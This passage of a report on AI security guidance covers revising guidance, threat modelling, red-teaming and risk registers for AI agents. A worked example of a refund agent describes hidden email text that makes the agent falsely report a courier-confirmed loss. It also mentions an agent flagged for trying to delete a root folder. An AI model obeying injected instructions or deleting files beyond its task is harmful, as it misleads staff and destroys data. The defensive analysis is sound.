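The criticism is stronger when it concerns who the practices are for and the fact that they are voluntary. NIST and its partners wrote them for the organisation whose agent causes an incident, and the affected organisation has no comparable set of steps. A voluntary document also gives it no right to be told about the incident. If a developer's monitoring fails, the developer can't warn anyone, and the victim may see only an ordinary intrusion from an unfamiliar address. Victims can still use general incident guidance to contain an intrusion and preserve evidence, so "dangerously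 exposed" goes too far. A short companion document for affected organisations would address much of the criticism.

### How issuers revise their advice

Issuing interim advice is the quickest way to update guidance. The NCSC published its August post while the incidents were still in the news and said that formal guidance would replace it. However, readers may base a policy on advice that its publisher plans to replace. Interim advice is therefore better suited to settings that an engineer can change in an afternoon than to clauses in a five-year contract.

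Version numbers help readers tell editions apart, and the US agencies marked the Key Practices "Ver 1.0". But a number or date doesn't show what has changed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security last modified its edition of *Careful adoption* on 10 September 2026, and a company that had used the July text would have to compare the two to see what changed.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has a better way of recording revisions, although its rules are not specific to AI. *Incident Response* (2026) includes a dated list of changes beside each requirement. For one requirement, the 13 October entry lists only that FedRAMP had linked it to two more controls in a NIST catalogue, so a supplier can see at once that the requirement itself has not changed. Issuers of AI guidance could do the same with little effort.

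A call for comment is slower, but it can catch mistakes before publication. The UK government took eight months to go from draft to final Code, and its consultation led to the extra principle on disposing of data and models. Consultation matters more because readers often have no way to report a flaw in a standard between editions.

An issuer can also update a code to match a later standard. When the UK government published its Code, it planned to revise the Code and the implementation guide to mirror the standard that ETSI would develop from them. Suppliers would then have one set of requirements instead of two slightly different ones. But a code tied to a standard can be updated only as fast as the standards body works, and the standard's content can be older than its publication date suggests. EN 304 223 dates from December 2025 but has the same thirteen principles as the Code, which officials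 drafted in 2024, so a buyer who chose it for its later date would get little more guidance on agents.

Keeping up also means tracking new documents on related subjects. Besides its guidance on agents and harnesses, the Australian directorate has issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, and a publication, *Securing AI testing environments*. An organisation that checks only for a new edition of *Careful adoption* would miss both.

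### What an old edition costs

When an organisation copies guidance into its own policies, those policies don't change when the guidance is revised. Suppose a company had copied the draft UK Code into its contracts in May 2024. The contracts would require suppliers to be able to restore a system to a known good state, which the final Code only recommends, but would not require them to publish hashes of their models, which the final Code does.

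Correcting this can be expensive. Suppose the hospital with the appointment chatbot has 30 AI suppliers, and each contract sets out its security requirements in full. If the hospital wants to add the NCSC's advice on network access, and each amendment takes £1,500 of legal and staff time, the change would cost £45,000, and any supplier could refuse or ask for more money. If all the contracts had referred to one security schedule, with a procedure for changing it, the hospital might have spent £5,000 on revising the schedule and £1,500 on each of six suppliers that objected, for a total of £14,000.

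The hospital could instead require suppliers to follow "the latest edition" of a document. This avoids amendments, but suppliers would be promising to follow text that nobody has written yet, and cautious ones would charge more to cover the risk. A grace period makes the promise easier to accept. Ohio's safe harbour, for example, gives businesses a year to conform to a revised framework.

Internal policies are easier to change, provided someone reviews them. If new advice arrives at random times, an organisation that reviews its policy every twelve months will take six months on average to consider it, and one that reviews every six months will take three. Even that can be too slow. If the retailer started its refund agent on 1 June 2026 and set the first review for 1 December, it would take almost fifteen weeks to consider the NCSC's August advice.

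The retailer can shorten the delay by adding events that trigger an earlier review:

- an issuer revises or replaces a document that the retailer used
- the supplier changes the model, or the developers give the agent a new tool
- the agent causes an incident or nearly does
- a security agency publishes advice after incidents elsewhere

Someone has to watch for these events, so the head of customer service, who owns the control, could ask a developer to subscribe to the agencies' alerts. Most alerts will take only a few minutes to handle. The review should start with the retailer's record of decisions, which shows which edition of the guidance the retailer used and the reasons it gave for its decisions.

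In August that review would have been short, because the retailer's controls already matched most of the NCSC's advice. But the developers had written their rules for the mailbox, the orders and the payments, so they might have found that the server running the agent could still connect to any address on the internet. They would then need to block all but the few connections the agent uses, and add an attempt to make a blocked connection to the tests they run after every change.

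## How organisations find and test what the guidance leaves out

An organisation can learn what its guidance omits before a new edition comes out. It can study its own system, attack it, investigate what has gone wrong and keep a list of the risks that remain. Many security teams already go beyond the programmes they have to follow.

### What security teams add to required programmes

In *Above and Beyond* (2022), Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues surveyed American security professionals whose organisations use compliance programmes, such as those for health records and card payments. They recruited 100 people, then excluded 41 who weren't qualified and 19 who didn't finish. Of the 40 who remained, 14 worked in government and 11 in information technology. Half worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

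Only 10 of the 40 thought that compliance protected their organisation adequately from most threats. Yet 37 said that their organisation had added measures of its own, including seven of those ten. The researchers offered a list of 18 measures and space for others. These were some of the most common answers:

| Added measure | Participants reporting it |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | 32 |
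| Software that detects suspicious activity on computers | 26 |
| Regular reviews of who has access to what | 21 |
| Searching the network for intruders already inside | 20 |
| Hands-on training | 19 |
| Threat modelling | 16 |

Security incidents were the most common reason for adding a measure. Twenty-one participants mentioned one, although the researchers hadn't asked about incidents. Budget influenced the choice for 20 participants, and outside experts or marketing did for 16. Some measures added after an incident were unrelated to its cause. One participant's organisation bought a new security platform instead of finding out why its existing tools had failed.

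Nearly all the participants (37) said the additions required time, money or staff. Thirteen had trouble keeping them up to date, and eleven described measures that did little or no good because they were poorly managed. One organisation paid a six-figure sum for intrusion detection systems that never left storage. Another invited people to report flaws, but nobody worked through the backlog of reports.

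The proportion of participants who added measures, 37 of 40, can't be assumed to hold for organisations that use voluntary AI guidance, because the participants chose to take part, their programmes were mostly compulsory, and the survey wasn't about AI. Some may also have counted a measure as extra when their programme required it, although Stevens and colleagues checked many of the answers and judged nearly all of them correct. The reasons for adding measures probably apply to AI guidance better than the proportion does. Ten participants said compliance failed to cover emerging threats, which is at least as likely with AI, and 33 used a voluntary framework, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. An organisation that follows AI guidance voluntarily has the added difficulty of dividing its money between a baseline and additions when neither is required.

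### Threat modelling

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out how a particular system could fail or be attacked. In its practitioner's guide, *SoK* (2026) advises teams working on AI agents to list the agent's tools, data and connections, the possible adversaries and the worst outcomes. The team then uses this list to choose controls and set targets for testing.

People who build a system can often name risks that a published list lacks. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents and compared their concerns with the AI Risk Atlas, which combines risks from several frameworks. The atlas didn't fully capture three of the ten agent risks that emerged: agents breaking their own policies, errors that compound over many steps, and delays that do the same. However, the developers paid more attention to whether their product would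 succeed than to privacy or lost jobs. A threat-modelling session should therefore include people from outside the development team.

The retailer with the refund agent could use a method called Center of Gravity, which began as a military strategy. Its staff would look for the thing everything else depends on, then ask what could make it fail.

| Question | The retailer's answer for refunds over £50 |
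|---|---|
| What is the goal? | To refund customers who are owed money, and nobody else |
| What does the process use? | The model, mailbox, order database, payment system and clerks |
| What does everything else depend on? | The clerk's approval |
| What does the clerk have to do? | Judge whether the complaint is true |
| What does the clerk use to do it? | The agent's summary of the email and the order |
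| What would make the summary fail? | A customer's false claim that looks like a fact from the retailer's records |
| Who could cause this? | Anyone with a real order and an email account |
| What would prevent it? | Showing the clerk the records themselves |

Suppose a customer receives a £400 coat, then emails to say it never came. The customer hides text in the email instructing the agent to report that the courier has confirmed the loss. The agent can't refund more than £50, but it can write a summary containing that false confirmation, and a clerk who trusts the summary will approve the refund. All the controls on the agent would have worked. It would have read only one thread and stayed within its refund limit, and the log would correctly name the clerk who approved the payment.

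The retailer's twelve-item list covers what the agent can do but not what it tells people. The staff had already worried about clerks who approve refunds without reading, but this attack would also fool clerks who read everything.

The best evidence for threat modelling comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught 25 of its staff the Center of Gravity method in a one-hour class, then spent an hour with each of them applying it to their own job (*The Battle for New York*). The staff proposed 147 different measures, 64% of which were new to the organisation. Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 were using the method routinely. Over 120 days, the measures the organisation adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. Staff also fixed three flaws in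 public web servers.

There was no control group, so some of the 541 attempts might have failed anyway. The staff also knew that researchers were assessing the method, which may have made them more enthusiastic. In slides for *The Battle for New York*, Stevens described the training as having no additional cost. That leaves out about 50 hours of staff time for the classes and individual sessions, plus the work of putting the measures in place, though 50 hours is a small amount of time for an organisation that protects a city.

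### Adversarial testing

The retailer still has to test the threats that its threat model leads it to suspect. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out that even a well-known, documented threat may never have been demonstrated against a working agent. For an agent that handles email or payments, *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends adversarial testing, or red teaming, before deployment and examining the agent's whole sequence of actions. At the retailer, that sequence runs from the customer's email to the clerk's decision.

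The developers build a copy of the system with invented customers and no real money. They send it 100 complaints containing hidden text, and six produce a false summary. The attack success rate is successful attacks divided by attempts, so here it is 6%.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that this rate varies from one session to the next and means little unless the attacks suit the business.

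Even if all 100 of the retailer's test attempts failed, the attack could still work. If its true success rate were 3%, the chance of 100 independent attempts all failing would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A real attacker can also try wording that the developers never thought of. Changing what the clerk sees is safer than relying on the model to resist every email.

Testing can also reveal weaknesses in how people respond. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* explains that in a red-team assessment, the agency imitates a real attack to check whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In August 2026 CISA published an account of two such exercises, run at the same time with similar methods. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that one organisation was in the government sector and the other in the water sector. Both had asked for the test.

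The government organisation's detection software produced alerts about the intrusion, but staff were also receiving thousands of false alarms. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that staff looked at some of the genuine alerts, couldn't work out who owned the system or what it was for, and dismissed them. They had no written procedure for passing on doubtful cases. CISA's team read the security staff's email to see whether they had detected the intrusion, and found that nobody had noticed it.

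At the water organisation, three people clicked on a malicious link. Security staff isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the exercise, CISA had to ask the organisation for the access that a successful attacker would have had. With that access, the team took control of the main network, so "passes" in the headline is an overstatement. Both organisations had the same gap in their cloud security.

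An auditor could have ticked "detection software" for both organisations. Two exercises can't show how common either result is, and neither concerned AI. But the retailer could easily repeat the government organisation's mistake if its payment system flagged odd refunds and the finance team didn't know who was responsible for the agent. The retailer can test for this by triggering a false alarm on a Saturday and timing the response.

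### Incidents and near-misses

Organisations often learn about gaps in the guidance from incidents, but near-misses can reveal them with less harm. One of the IBM developers told Lee and colleagues that the company's cyber security team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level folder that contains all the others.

Suppose a clerk at the retailer reads that a parcel is lost, checks the courier's website and finds a signature. She rejects the refund and the retailer loses nothing, but it should still ask why she checked. A control worked if the procedure told her to check, but if she just happened to recognise the customer's name, the retailer was lucky and the next clerk may pay the refund. The review should also look for other places where staff rely on the agent's account of a record. Staff will report more near-misses if they don't expect to be blamed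 for them.

### The register of remaining risks

The retailer already keeps a record of the recommendations it rejected, but the false summary would not appear there because no recommendation on the list mentions it. A risk register has one entry for each risk, whether or not any guidance covers it.

Before filling in an entry, the team can draw a bow-tie diagram, as the IBM developers did in their interviews. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes and preventive controls on one side and its consequences and the controls that limit the damage on the other. For the false summary, making hidden text visible is a preventive control, while the £500 limit on a clerk's refund caps the loss from each mistake.

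| Entry | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Risk | Hidden text makes the agent misreport an order, and a clerk approves an undeserved refund |
| Source | Threat model; 6 of 100 test emails produced a false summary |
| Expected loss now | £3,000 a year (10 refunds averaging £300) |
| Treatment | Show the clerk the delivery record and the full email, with hidden text visible, next to the summary |
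| Expected loss afterwards | £600 a year (2 refunds) |
| Decision | Treat, then accept the remainder |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Evidence | Fake requests in the clerks' queue each month; the email test after every change |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if the model changes or a false summary gets through |

The new screen costs £1,200 to build. Clerks handle 2,000 larger refunds a year, and an extra half-minute on each adds up to about 17 hours of their time, or £250. The retailer would spend £1,450 in the first year to prevent an expected £2,400 of losses. All these figures are guesses, but writing them down lets the finance team challenge them. The retailer can replace them with real numbers after six months.

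Another risk is that a customer falsely claims a £30 parcel never came. The risk's owner accepts this loss because investigating each claim would cost more than the refund. The head of customer service can accept a loss of the retailer's money, but acceptance is less straightforward when other people bear the harm, such as customers who haven't agreed to the loss of their personal data.

A register can also become a formality. Lee and colleagues found that developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether their safeguards worked, so an entry marked only "mitigated" is of little use without a test result and a date.

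### Independent checks and their limits

The head of customer service has an incentive to believe that the controls work, so somebody else should check them. An outside assessor can confirm much of the retailer's work in a day or two by trying a £51 refund, waiting for a credential to expire and comparing the log with the bank statement. It is much harder to establish how the model will react to future emails.

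*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. It reports that standards and frameworks have multiplied, but that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with them. Existing audit procedures don't suit risks such as poisoned training data, and experts disagree about what to test. Reliable testing tools don't yet exist for many attacks on AI.

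Gekker and colleagues want assessors to test what an organisation has implemented as well as review its documents. They also call for research into whether different assessors reach the same result and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. Without that research, a good score is weak evidence of security.

Some of the people making this case would profit from it. Three work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits to AI companies, and another co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for agents. They disclose these interests, and RAND, the research organisation where several of the others work, had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias. The finding is also consistent with the UK Code's implementation guide, which has no methods for verifying conformity.

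Gekker and colleagues note that organisations often give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack or have no means of ensuring that anyone fixes the faults they find. Before hiring testers, the retailer should agree that they may target the clerks as well as the software. It should also set deadlines for repairs and pay for a second test. A clean report would be useful, but it would mean only that these testers didn't succeed in the time they had, and wouldn't prove that the agent is secure.

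### What an organisation can truthfully claim

Companies often say publicly how they use guidance, and customers may take the words to mean more than the company intended. "Informed by" and "aligned with" have no standard definitions in AI security guidance. The table gives sensible minimum meanings.

| Claim | What it should mean | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Informed by | The organisation used the document to make decisions | The edition, and a record of decisions it influenced |
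| Aligned with | The organisation compared its practice with every relevant item and follows most of them | The full comparison, including exceptions |
| Conforms to | The organisation meets every applicable requirement | Proof for each requirement, and a statement of who checked it |
| Certified to | An independent certification body audited the organisation and confirmed conformity | A current certificate stating its edition and scope |

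The retailer can say that *Careful adoption* informed the design of its refund agent. It can say "aligned with" if it also publishes its exceptions, such as the second agent it decided not to use. It shouldn't say "conforms to", because the agencies wrote recommendations and set no test for conformity. It could claim conformity with the UK Code if it met every applicable "shall" provision.

No company can truthfully say it is "certified to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework", because NIST offers no such certification. The retailer also can't present its model supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as its own, and the supplier's auditor has probably never seen the refund agent.

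A plain statement may serve customers better than any of the four phrases, because they can understand it without having read any guidance. The retailer could write: "An AI agent can refund up to £50 without human approval. We test this limit after every change. No outside organisation has checked it."

### A version that small firms can afford

A business with ten employees can't hire a red team or keep a security analyst on duty. Most of the evidence comes from larger organisations, and only five of the 40 participants in *Above and Beyond* worked somewhere with 50 employees or fewer. Small firms would be right to ignore advice to go beyond the guidance if that meant copying New York City.

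However, much of the useful work needs attention more than money. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the water organisation's better result to knowing what normal activity looks like and letting staff act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. WaterISAC represents the water sector and may be keen to report its success stories, but its explanation agrees with CISA's. One participant in *Above and Beyond* likewise advised organisations with little money to routinely review software updates and powerful accounts, and to talk through how they would respond to an incident.

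For a small firm with one AI agent, a proportionate version would contain:

- one page listing what the agent can read, change and spend
- an hour's discussion between two people about the worst things that could happen
- a fixed limit in the payment or booking system, outside the model
- five hostile test messages after every change
- a register of perhaps five risks, each with a named owner
- written instructions for switching the agent off, and permission for any employee to use them

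Two people could do the first round in three hours each, and one person could continue the work in an hour a month. That is 18 hours in the first year, or £450 at £25 an hour. The work won't find everything that professional testers would.

A small firm can make up for some of the testing it can't afford by giving the agent less power. If it can't afford to test an agent that pays refunds, it can let the agent draft them and have the owner check the order before issuing each one. A small clinic needs more than minimal checks, because a leak of medical records harms patients just as badly when the clinic has only ten employees. If it can't pay for proper checks, it should not give the agent access to those records.
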